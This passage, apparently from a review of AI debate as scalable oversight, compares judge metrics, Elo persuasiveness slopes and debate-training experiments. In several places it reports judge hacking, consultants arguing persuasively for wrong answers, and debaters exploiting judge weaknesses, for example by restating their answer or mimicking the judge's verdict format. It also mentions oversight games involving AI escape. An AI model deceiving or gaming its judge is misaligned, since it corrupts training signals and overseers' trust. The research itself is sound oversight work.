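J is how much more often a right answer earns the reward than a wrong one. This is the reward gap from the discussion of assigned consultancy.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on evaluating model judges, recommends J for three reasons. It does not depend on the share of right answers, it treats right and wrong answers symmetrically, and it reflects how well the judge preserves real differences between models. The third reason follows from the share of a model's answers that the judge accepts, which is (1 − d) + qJ. If one model is right 80% of the time and another 70%, a judge with a J of 0.6 accepts six percentage points more of the better model's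 answers. A judge with a J of zero accepts both models' answers equally often. This assumes that h and d are the same for both models, which may not hold if the better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

### When a judge says yes more often

The logic puzzle results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* show how far the scores can diverge. Opus 4.6 proposed solutions to 119 puzzles, 72 of them correct, and Opus 4.5 judged the solutions. The counts and scores below are calculated from the published error rates and include, for comparison, a judge that accepts every solution.

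| What the judge saw | Right answers accepted, of 72 | Wrong answers rejected, of 47 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | J | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 47 | 28 | 63.0% | 62.4% | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Open consultancy | 69 | 14 | 69.7% | 62.8% | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Debate | 71 | 25 | 80.7% | 75.9% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Accepts everything | 72 | 0 | 60.5% | 50.0% | 0.38 | 0 | Undefined |

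The consultant's speeches raised accuracy by almost seven points but barely changed J. With the speeches, the judge accepted 22 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones, which were similar shares of all the right and wrong answers (31% and 30%). Accuracy rose mainly because the set contained more right answers than wrong ones. A model rewarded by this judge would have had almost the same incentive to be right with or without the speeches.

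The Matthews coefficient also rose after consultancy, because the judge made fewer rejections and a larger share of them were correct. With the solution alone, 28 of 53 rejections were correct, and after consultancy 14 of 17 were. That reliability matters to someone who acts on individual verdicts. Debate beat both baselines on every score, so the choice of metric affects only the size of its lead here.

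Macro-F1 depends on how often a judge accepts answers, even when the judge is guessing. Suppose a judge sees 100 right and 100 wrong answers and accepts 90 of each at random. The F1 score is 180/280 = 0.64 for right answers and 20/120 = 0.17 for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.40. A judge who accepts half of each at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50. Youden's J is zero for both judges because neither can tell right answers from wrong ones.

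| Share accepted at random | Accuracy, half the answers right | Macro-F1, half right | Accuracy, three-quarters right | Macro-F1, three-quarters right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 70% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.33 | 75% | 0.43 |

On a balanced set, a judge who accepts answers more often gets a lower macro-F1 but the same accuracy. When most answers are right, accuracy rises steeply with the share accepted, while macro-F1 changes much less.

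If a judge who can tell right answers from wrong ones starts accepting a share t of all answers without looking at them, J falls to (1 − t)J. A score should fall in this case, because those verdicts carry no information.

### The dispute over macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because accuracy would favour judges who default to one verdict. In 2026, Michael objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it tends to be higher for a judge who splits verdicts evenly and he expected judges to side with the proposer more often after consultancy. If judges accepted half the answers after debate and 90% after consultancy, debate would score better even if every verdict were a guess. Earlier debate studies had avoided the problem by making each side right half the time and reporting accuracy, so he asked for the accuracies.

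Michael put the scores of the two guessing judges at 0.50 and 0.18. The 0.18 is close to the second judge's F1 score for wrong answers alone, and its macro-F1 would be about 0.40. The distortion on a balanced set is therefore about ten points, which is smaller than he suggested but enough to explain most of a 14-point gain.

Elasky and colleagues replied that their proposers were right 55% to 78% of the time, so accuracy would favour consultancy. They pointed out that a judge who always agreed with the consultant on the Opus puzzles would get 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They said the real judge did always agree, but their published error rates imply that it rejected 14 of the 47 wrong answers.

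They acknowledged that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge accepts a program, and checked how much this mattered for Qwen3.5-122B's programs, which the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged. The judge accepted 79.0% of them after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in acceptance rates accounts for about one point of the 14-point gain. The effect is small because the two rates are close and almost three-quarters of the programs were correct.

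Elasky and colleagues also released the differences in accuracy and balanced accuracy. The table sets them beside the differences in macro-F1, all in points.

| Task | Debater and judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | +10.8 | +14.0 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | +10.9 | +13.1 | +15.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | +2.5 | +6.3 | +15.5 |
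| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | +5.0 | +5.8 | +6.4 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +3.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | +7.6 | +14.3 | +14.1 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

For the larger Qwen pair on code, debate gained 7.6 points in accuracy and 14.3 in balanced accuracy. In every 1,000 programs, 737 are right and 263 are wrong. Based on the published error rates, the judge accepted about 702 of the right programs after consultancy and 703 after debate, but its rejections of wrong ones rose from about 103 to 176. The 73 extra correct rejections add about seven points to accuracy. Balanced accuracy rises more because they raise d by 28 points, and it counts half of that. J rose by twice as much as balanced accuracy, or almost 29 points.

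Michael's concern is stronger for mathematics with the same pair, where macro-F1 rises by 15.5 points but balanced accuracy by only 6.3. This is probably because the F1 score for wrong answers rises steeply when a judge who rejects almost nothing starts rejecting a few more answers. Suppose a judge accepts all 780 right answers and rejects 20 of 220 wrong ones, then improves to rejecting 50. Balanced accuracy rises by about seven points, accuracy by three and macro-F1 by eleven.

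The choice of metric changes the size of some gains, but the same five pairings show significant gains in accuracy, balanced accuracy and J. Balanced accuracy or J is still a better single measure of debate's advantage than accuracy.

### What each kind of error costs

J gives the same weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats wrong acceptances as more serious in training, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrong rejections only withhold a reward.

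The argument works well when a team trains a model to imitate the answers that the judge accepted, because wrong acceptances lower the quality of the training set, while wrong rejections mean that the judge must mark more answers. Suppose two judges each mark 500 right and 500 wrong answers. A generous judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones, and a cautious judge accepts 65% and 5%. Both have a J of 0.6. The generous judge accepts 475 right answers and 175 wrong ones, so 27% of the training set is wrong. The cautious judge accepts 325 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so 7% is wrong, but would have to mark about 1,460 answers to collect 475 right ones.

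Many reinforcement learning methods compare each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so when the judge wrongly rejects a correct answer, the model becomes less likely to give it again. Wrong rejections therefore become rarer as training continues, but the model may have abandoned a correct method by then. Wrong acceptances become more frequent because the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts, which is how judge hacking starts.

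Wrong acceptances also matter more on hard problems, where fewer programs are right. After debate, the Qwen judge accepted about 95% of right programs and 33% of wrong ones. If only 5% of the programs had been right, 87% of those it accepted would have been wrong.

Most of the judges' errors in these experiments came from accepting wrong answers. Such errors made up at least 70% of the total in 14 of the 20 combinations of model pairing and procedure on code and logic. Elasky and colleagues report that debate cut the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three successful pairings, but they divide the number of wrong answers accepted by all verdicts, while the usual definition divides it by the number of wrong answers judged. By the usual definition, the rate for the larger Qwen pair on code fell from about 61% to 33%.

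Debate can also shift this error in the opposite direction. In an earlier study, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Their judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both participants were wrong, and reading the debate strengthened this tendency. The faulty coding tests may explain part of this, but in any subject, a judge who hears two debaters confidently defend wrong answers has little basis for a sound verdict.

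### Using the judge's confidence

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how sure the judge was. A calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the Brier score, which averages (c − o)², where c is the probability the judge assigned to an answer and o is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Giving 90% to a right answer scores 0.01, and giving 90% to a wrong one scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

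Khan and colleagues asked their human judges for a confidence between 5% and 95%. Judges had better Brier scores after debates than after consultancies. They were also underconfident after debates, as they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. The 95% cap can explain only a little of this underconfidence.

Confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. A judge who was right 88% of the time and reported 88% confidence on every question would be perfectly calibrated, but those reports would not help anyone tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The human judges' confidence was more informative. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence in non-interactive debates, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the discarded verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. Debate was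 more accurate than consultancy at every confidence cut-off.

For labels, the benefit depends on what happens to the uncertain questions. Discarding the least confident 350 of 1,000 verdicts removes about 80 wrong labels but also about 270 right ones. A team with a reliable expert could instead send those 350 questions to the expert and keep the other 650 verdicts. This would use 65% fewer expert labels than having the expert answer everything, and about 96% of the team's labels would be right. However, this saving requires an expert who can answer the hard questions, and scalable oversight tries to avoid assuming that one exists.

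Judges' confidence is also useful when several people judge the same question. Khan and colleagues added up the confidence given to each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, which worked better than counting votes. With up to six judges per question, methods of this kind raised accuracy after debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

Their model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, read the same transcripts, but its confidence was much less informative, and it was overconfident under every procedure. The experimenters reported that in 25% of cases, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict while it remained more than 98% confident. Discarding its less confident verdicts still left debate ahead of consultancy, but accuracy after consultancy stayed low even on its most confident verdicts. A team that used the judge's probability as the training reward would therefore give almost full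 reward to many wrong answers.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gives the human result some support on a different kind of question. People with mainstream or sceptical beliefs judged factual claims, and debate improved their calibration and raised overall accuracy by 10% compared with a single adviser.

### The advantage of telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would give over 90% judge accuracy with no oversight.

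They also consider both usual baselines too weak. It is not obvious how to adjust direct QA for the information a stronger model would have given the judge. Beating assigned consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing the wrong side half the time.

They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

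ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the model has argued for the wrong one. They come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. OpenTrust scores log 1 − log 1 = 0, as it should.

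In a debate where identical models write simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the model takes. This makes p_false equal to 1 − p_true, so the ASD adds nothing to a score of the judge's own probabilities. Its advantage is that experimenters can also apply it to one-sided procedures without deciding how often the adviser would be wrong. They can apply it to direct QA too, where the model scores higher when it agrees with the answer the judge already favoured.

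The logarithm has an odd effect. Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.06 give the same ASD as 0.8 and 0.6, although the gap between them is only a tenth as large. The score also becomes infinite when p_false reaches zero. In practice, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on the Brier score, and the formula they give for it simplifies to

2(p_true − p_false).

When a judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, this averages exactly 2J, so their metric extends the reward gap to judges who report probabilities.

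The demonstration used 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by a model. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the advocates were versions of Claude 3.5, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The highest possible score is 2.

| Procedure | ASD, Brier version |
|---|---|
| Debate, four variants | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct QA | 1.24 |
| One model's case, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
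| Assigned consultancy with questions, four variants | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored best, less than 0.2 above direct QA and about 1 or more above consultancy. When the scores are converted back into probabilities, the judge assigned the right answer a probability of about 81% on average when working alone and 85% to 86% after a simultaneous debate. An improvement of four or five percentage points on 100 easy problems is modest evidence for debate.

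The very low scores for consultancy are more striking. A judge who read one model's case without asking questions did far better, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate. But they also gave the consultants different instructions from the other advocates, including telling them that it did not matter whether their answer or arguments were correct. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the instructions.

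The method also depends on models being able to imitate honesty and deception when told to. A model that had learned during training to deceive might argue for a false answer much better than one merely prompted to do so.

### From the reward gap to labels

The ASD and J come closer to a claim about labels than accuracy does, because they measure how strongly each verdict favours a right answer over a wrong one. The earlier formula for the number of verdicts needed used one accuracy for right and wrong answers alike. When h and d differ, and errors are still random, that number is proportional to

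[h(1 − h) + d(1 − d)] / J².

Because of the numerator, two judges with the same J can require different numbers of verdicts. For example, J is 0.6 both for a judge with h and d at 80% and for one with h at 100% and d at 60%, but the first requires a third more verdicts.

For the larger Qwen pair on code, the formula gives 0.68 for debate, 2.4 for open consultancy and 3.4 for answer-only judging. Consultancy would need about 3.5 times as many verdicts as debate, and answer-only judging about 5 times as many. If overall accuracy replaced both h and d, the ratio of consultancy to debate would be 2.3. These figures come from the original judge prompt, which lowered the baselines' performance, so debate would save less with a better prompt.

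The calculation also gives every question equal weight. A procedure with a reward gap of 0.8 on nine questions in ten and −0.4 on the tenth, where the judge prefers the wrong answer, has an average gap of 0.68. That is higher than the average for a procedure with a gap of 0.6 on every question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst ASD as well as the average, mainly because a single undetected failure by a capable system might do serious damage. The worst cases also limit how many labels a procedure can save, because each additional verdict on a question with a negative gap pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

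## Judge accuracy as debaters become more persuasive

A judge who is accurate with today's debaters may become less accurate once training has made them better at winning. Khan and colleagues tested for this by putting debaters of different strengths before the same judge. The persuasiveness slope is the change in judge accuracy as debaters become better at winning. A positive slope suggests that pressure to win also makes the verdicts more accurate. If the slope is negative, a team that trains its models to win will get less accurate labels as training goes on.

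### Making debaters stronger

Khan and colleagues mostly strengthened their debaters without training them. In best-of-N selection, a debater writes N versions of an argument and a preference model chooses one. The preference model was GPT-4-Turbo, with nearly the same instructions as the judge and no access to the story. It was shown each version alongside a placeholder argument in which the opponent simply claimed to be right. The debate then used the version that led the model to assign the highest probability to the debater's answer.

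Critique and revision also made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-N selection worked better. In critique and revision, a critic that can read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, the preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft.

Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters by applying the two methods in different amounts to four language models. Testing every pair would have taken 190 matches, so they ran a Swiss tournament, which pairs players with similar records. Each debater played four matches. The matches used 291 questions about the QuALITY stories, and each pair argued every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend.

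### From wins to Elo ratings

The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns wins and losses into one number per player. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that best predicted the win rates in the tournament, with plain Claude 2.1 fixed at zero. Across their model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5 with the same selection had −60. The difference is 201 points, so GPT-4-Turbo should win

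1 / (1 + 10^(−201/400)) = 1 / 1.314 = 76%

of debates between them.

A team can calculate these ratings without knowing the correct answers, which makes them attractive when labels are scarce. To test whether debaters had an advantage when arguing for the right answer, Khan and colleagues used the correct answers to fit two further ratings for each debater, one for arguing for the right answer and one for arguing for the wrong answer. Putting those two ratings into the same formula gives the judge's expected accuracy when two copies of a debater face each other.

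A debater can therefore become stronger overall while judge accuracy rises, falls or stays the same. In the invented cases below, the average of the two ratings rises from 0 to 100 in three different ways.

| Debater | Rating with right answer | Rating with wrong answer | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | −50 | 64% |
| Improves equally on both sides | 150 | 50 | 64% |
| Improves more with right answers | 200 | 0 | 76% |
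| Improves more with wrong answers | 100 | 100 | 50% |

One advantage of debate is that a rhetorical trick that works equally well for either answer cancels out, because both copies of the model use it. Judge accuracy therefore rises with the debaters' persuasiveness only if their improvements help the case for the correct answer more than the case for the incorrect one.

### The slopes for debate and consultancy

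In the tournament, models had higher ratings when they argued for correct answers, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating whether the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5.

With assigned consultancy, judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Selecting for persuasive arguments helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, so selection could improve their deceptive arguments more.

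Part of the negative slope is arithmetic. A consultant's win rate is simply how often the judge agrees with it, and a judge who agrees too often cannot be accurate. If the win rate w is above 50%, accuracy is at most

3/2 − w,

or 70% with a consultant who wins 80% of the time and 58% with one who wins 92% of the time. According to NYU's Alignment Research Group, the judge in the Khan experiment agreed with the strongest consultants 80% to 92% of the time. Debate has no such limit, because one debater's win is the other's loss.

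Khan and colleagues also added a point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy before fitting the consultancy line. The point is correct by definition but was not observed. The fall in accuracy is still bad for anyone who supervises a model through consultancy, but it doesn't show how much the consultants had learned about deception, since a credulous judge who became more credulous would produce the same line.

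### What the ratings measure

Elo ratings in these experiments reflect a particular judge's preferences, some of which have nothing to do with truth. Khan and colleagues found that longer arguments received higher ratings when they let debaters write 100, 200 or 300 words, so they enforced a strict word limit in the main tournament.

The NYU group found cruder weaknesses in GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. Its error rate rose by ten percentage points when the debater defending the wrong answer began and ended its speech by stating that its answer was correct. Ending the speech in the format of the judge's own verdict was equally effective. Fine-tuning the judge on human verdicts removed both weaknesses, but a debater optimized more strongly to win might find others.

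Most of the selection in the Khan experiment also used the same model as the judge. With GPT-4-Base as the preference model instead, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the amount of selection. The slopes were also positive with two other judges, so the result did not depend entirely on GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. Human judges, however, were about equally accurate on debates by GPT-3.5 and by Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 selection, although Claude 2.1's rating of 79 was 139 points higher. They were more accurate on GPT-4-Turbo's debates than on either, so human accuracy still rose with debater rating overall, but the ratings did not predict the shape of the increase.

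Another limitation is the narrow range of debater skill. A debater with a 201-point lead still loses about one debate in four. GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving when selection went beyond 16 versions, although the run with 32 used a different sampling setting. Reinforcement learning can push a model much further, towards arguments it would almost never have written before training.

Results at low optimization pressure may not hold at high pressure. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in prover-estimator debate, a variant in which one model makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. The game is different, so this doesn't refute the slope in the Khan experiment, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate that slope far beyond the data.

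Better quotations may also explain more of the slope than debate does. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker ones more often invented or repeated quotations. The underlying language model predicted a debater's rating better than the amount of selection did. A more capable model will probably find better passages with or without an opponent, so a baseline without debate might have the same slope.

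### A baseline with the same slope

The NYU group tested this possibility in its preliminary work. It built 16 debaters by applying four levels of best-of-N selection to each of four fine-tuned models, and gave each debater one speech. Judge accuracy rose with debater strength, as in the Khan experiment. It rose almost identically in double consultancy, so the contest between debaters did not cause the increase.

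The researchers warned that experiments without such baselines can produce positive results that are not evidence for debate specifically. When the judge no longer favoured the consultant, judge accuracy stayed flat or rose slightly as consultants became more persuasive, even in single consultancy, whereas Khan and colleagues had found that it fell steeply.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained debaters to win and measured them at several checkpoints. Before this training, the model won 31% of debates against the average checkpoint, and by the end it won 67%. The final model beat the initial one 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶).

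Converting the win rates to Elo ratings puts the first model 139 points below the average and the last 123 points above it, a gain of 262 points. The direct matches between the two imply a similar gain of 269 points. Judge accuracy therefore rose by about 1.5 percentage points for every 100 Elo points. If the trend stayed linear, raising accuracy by another ten percentage points would require a debater strong enough to beat the current best one 98% of the time.

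Training a consultant raised its win rate from 36% to about 50%, with no detectable change in judge accuracy. The arithmetic limit does not explain this, because it lowers accuracy only when the win rate moves away from 50%, and here the win rate moved towards 50%. Double consultancy had no positive trend either. In his talk, Michael described debate as the only procedure with a significant positive slope.

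The later checkpoints are better evidence for debate than the earlier slopes. The 16 debaters in the preliminary work differed in their underlying models and training data, and better models and data would improve almost any kind of argument. The checkpoints all came from one model and differed only in how long it had trained to win, so comparing them comes much closer to isolating the effect of that training. However, a significant slope for debate and an insignificant one for double consultancy don't prove that the two slopes differ.

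Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned tricks that worked on only one judge, by showing the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Across checkpoints, the correlation between win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Debate training seems to have taught skills that other judges also reward, though the two judges may have shared weaknesses because both were OpenAI models of the same generation.

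### The proposer's accuracy against its win rate

The experiments so far plot judge accuracy on the vertical axis. In a 2026 post, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, instead plotted the accuracy of the proposer, the model that writes the solution, which is closer to what training is meant to improve.

The researchers did not train the proposer. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, and a small judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave each one a probability of being correct. They then calculated what best-of-n selection would choose. If r is a solution's rank among N, with the best-scoring solution ranked N, the chance of selecting it is

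(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. Raising n therefore simulates stronger pressure to please the judge, and the researchers could check whether the chosen solutions became more accurate or just more convincing.

The test used 28 questions from three sets: programming problems (LiveCodeBench), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each proof. Sonnet 4.6 could sometimes solve each question but usually got it wrong.

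When the judge read only a solution, more selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. The programming problems showed judge hacking, with the proposer's win rate rising while its accuracy fell.

The researchers then added a critic, with 50 critiques for each solution. This generally raised accuracy, and it reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and Lean proofs. Letting the proposer write a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles. On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, so it helped wrong proofs more than right ones.

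To control for debate's extra length, the researchers also tried giving the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal. This raised accuracy on all three sets. Debate still did better on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs. On the programming problems, letting the judge reason before its verdict helped mainly when there was no critic and made little difference otherwise.

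### No clear gain from a stronger critic

In theory, a critic under pressure to win should find more serious flaws, which should force the proposer to be right. To test this, the researchers selected the critiques that most lowered the judge's opinion of a solution. Overall, these critiques made no clear difference to the proposer's accuracy compared with ordinary ones. Selecting stronger rebuttals made no clear difference either.

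The effect of stronger selection varied across the ten programming problems. It helped on five of them because the best critiques worked out an input on which the program failed. On another problem, no critique found such an input, and selecting the most damaging critique made the proposer less accurate. Pressure to win seems to help only when the critic is able to prove its point.

A follow-up comment on the post suggests another reason for the null result. Even without selection, the method averages the judge's scores over many critiques of the same solution, and this averaging had a large effect. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming problems with rebuttals. The ordinary critic was therefore a stronger baseline than a single critique would have been.

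The experiment is small, and its estimates become noisier as selection increases because they then depend mostly on a few solutions and critiques. The researchers say they can't tell whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. They found similar overall patterns on 30 questions chosen with less regard to difficulty, which makes the results slightly more credible. They also switched off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, and the judge had good reason to distrust them.

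Selection among finished answers also cannot show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on the next. The researchers consider success in this test necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

### Elo gaps between judges and debaters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings to study how much weaker than the debaters a judge can be before supervision fails. It gives each model one rating as an overseer and another as the system trying to defeat the overseer. In debate, the judge is the overseer and wins by choosing the right answer; otherwise, the model that supplies the debaters wins.

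They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' replies. They modeled the relationship as flat for systems too weak to play, rising where general ability helps, and flat again where further ability makes no difference. If the slope of the rising part is 0.5, a judge with 100 more points of general ability gains 50 points in the game. Against an opponent that had the same rating before this gain, the judge's chance of being right would rise from 50% to 57%.

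In debates about TruthfulQA questions, more capable judges had higher ratings, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed with ability. Results were similar on QuALITY and a set of logic problems, but on BoolQ neither judges' nor debaters' ratings changed much. Engels and colleagues consider the debaters' results promising, since more capable debaters did not fool the judge more often. But the results also mean that more capable debaters did not help the judge choose the right answer more often, whereas in the Khan experiment they did. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that people like to chat with does not necessarily win debates.

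Engels and colleagues also estimated how likely nested oversight is to succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises one stronger still, and every step has to succeed. When the final system was 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate. It was between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, which involved finding a hidden traitor, detecting malicious code and containing an AI in a simulated escape.

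Debate's apparent lead is misleading because a judge who tosses a coin succeeds half the time in debate, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. A success rate of 51.7% corresponds to a lead of only 12 Elo points. If individual verdicts were 51.7% accurate and their errors were random, a team would need nearly 500 times as many verdicts as at 80% accuracy to tell right answers from wrong ones with the same confidence.

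### Adding labels to the graph

A persuasiveness slope measures how judge accuracy changes with the debaters' rating or win rate. It doesn't account for the number of labels used, so two methods could have the same slope even if one needed a hundred times as many verdicts to make its debaters equally strong.

The number of hidden scores can be large. In the Khan experiment, a three-round debate with best-of-16 selection required 96 preference-model scores before the judge gave a verdict, while a debate without selection required none. For each question, the Arcadia method used 50 judge scores with the solution alone, 2,500 with a critic and 50,000 with a rebuttal. Its judge cost only about $3 per question, so the number hardly matters when the judge is a small model, but a team could never get that many verdicts from people.

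Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on both sides of each of 1,252 questions, and every training debate branched into four endings for the judge to score. That makes about 10,000 verdicts in each of two rounds of training, or 20,000 in total, for a gain of four percentage points. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79% and errors were random, then by the earlier formula the team would need 34% fewer verdicts to reach the same confidence about an answer. The training would therefore save verdicts overall only on a job that would otherwise require more than roughly 58,000.

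That calculation treats the trained debaters only as a tool for labelling other answers. To support a claim about training, experimenters would have to record each checkpoint's policy accuracy and the number of verdicts used to reach it, both for debate and for a baseline with the same judge. They could then calculate label efficiency, including the labels used to train the judge and to decide when to stop.

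A team also needs correct answers to find out whether judge accuracy rises with the debaters' Elo ratings. It can raise those ratings without any correct answers, but they would also rise if the debaters were getting better at defending falsehoods. To rely on ratings in a new subject, the team would have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts in that subject and repeat the check as the debaters grew stronger.

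## Comparing policies trained with and without debate

Debate training is meant to produce a model that answers well outside a debate. Researchers who train on debate verdicts therefore measure policy accuracy, and their baseline is usually a single model rewarded by the same judge without a debate.

### Why the measure and the baseline change

Judge accuracy is a poor substitute for policy accuracy because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a judge initially accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but later in training, harsh critics lead it to accept only 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy's accuracy rises from 80% to 88% over the same period, judge accuracy falls from 86% to 38%. The policy can still keep improving because right answers earn the reward 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

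Earlier training experiments could measure little besides the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* assigned each debater an answer, so the model could learn to argue better but not to choose a better answer. In newer experiments, the model writes its own solution, so experimenters can measure whether its solutions improve.

A team not using debate would let the model answer freely and have the judge grade the answer, which is ordinary RLAIF. The newer experiments therefore use RLAIF as their baseline instead of assigned consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats answer-only judging as the closest match to RLAIF, with open consultancy as the next step up. Arcadia Alignment says its version without a critic is equivalent to training directly on the judge's reward.

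There are also theoretical reasons to test training directly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier work analysed the game between two debaters before a known judge and ignored the learning. It shows that in some cases the best way to learn from a judge is not an adversarial debate, and that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the model learns. A procedure that gives accurate verdicts could therefore still be a poor way to train.

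### Ground-truth reward as the ceiling

Experimenters train another copy of the model using the correct answers to find out how much better the judge's reward could be. The reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), requires a label for every training problem.

A model trained on correct answers gives only an approximate ceiling, because it can earn the reward through faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, and it can overfit. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size in their 2026 experiment, the model learned the training problems faster but did worse on new ones. A ceiling from a small set of labelled problems would therefore be lower, so debate would seem to come closer to it.

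In the same experiment, the model trained with ground-truth reward earned much more on training problems than on held-out ones, while the gap was much smaller when it was trained with a judge's reward. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. They suggest that this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question. A developer can't detect judge hacking by checking the judge's reward on held-out problems, because the reward rises there too.

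### How Kenton and colleagues trained with debate

The problems in the 2026 experiment resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Kenton and colleagues used half of them for training and half for validation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The model they trained started slightly below the judge's level but soon overtook it, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

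The model played both solver and critic, and neither the judge nor the other player could see each role's private reasoning. Only the critic's visible text had a word limit, set at 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to how far it went over. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The judge's instructions were nearly the same as in debate and still mentioned an opponent who would win if the solution was wrong, although there was no opponent.

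To update the model, the experimenters picked one turn at random for each problem. They sampled several versions of that turn, played each debate to the end and compared the rewards. About half of each batch therefore trained the solver and half trained the critic.

In most of the debate runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that changed the answer. In others, it was instructed to present the strongest case against every solution. It learned to attack solutions under both prompts because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected one. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they discard the critic after training. They compare it to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the client has done.

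### Deriving the 45%

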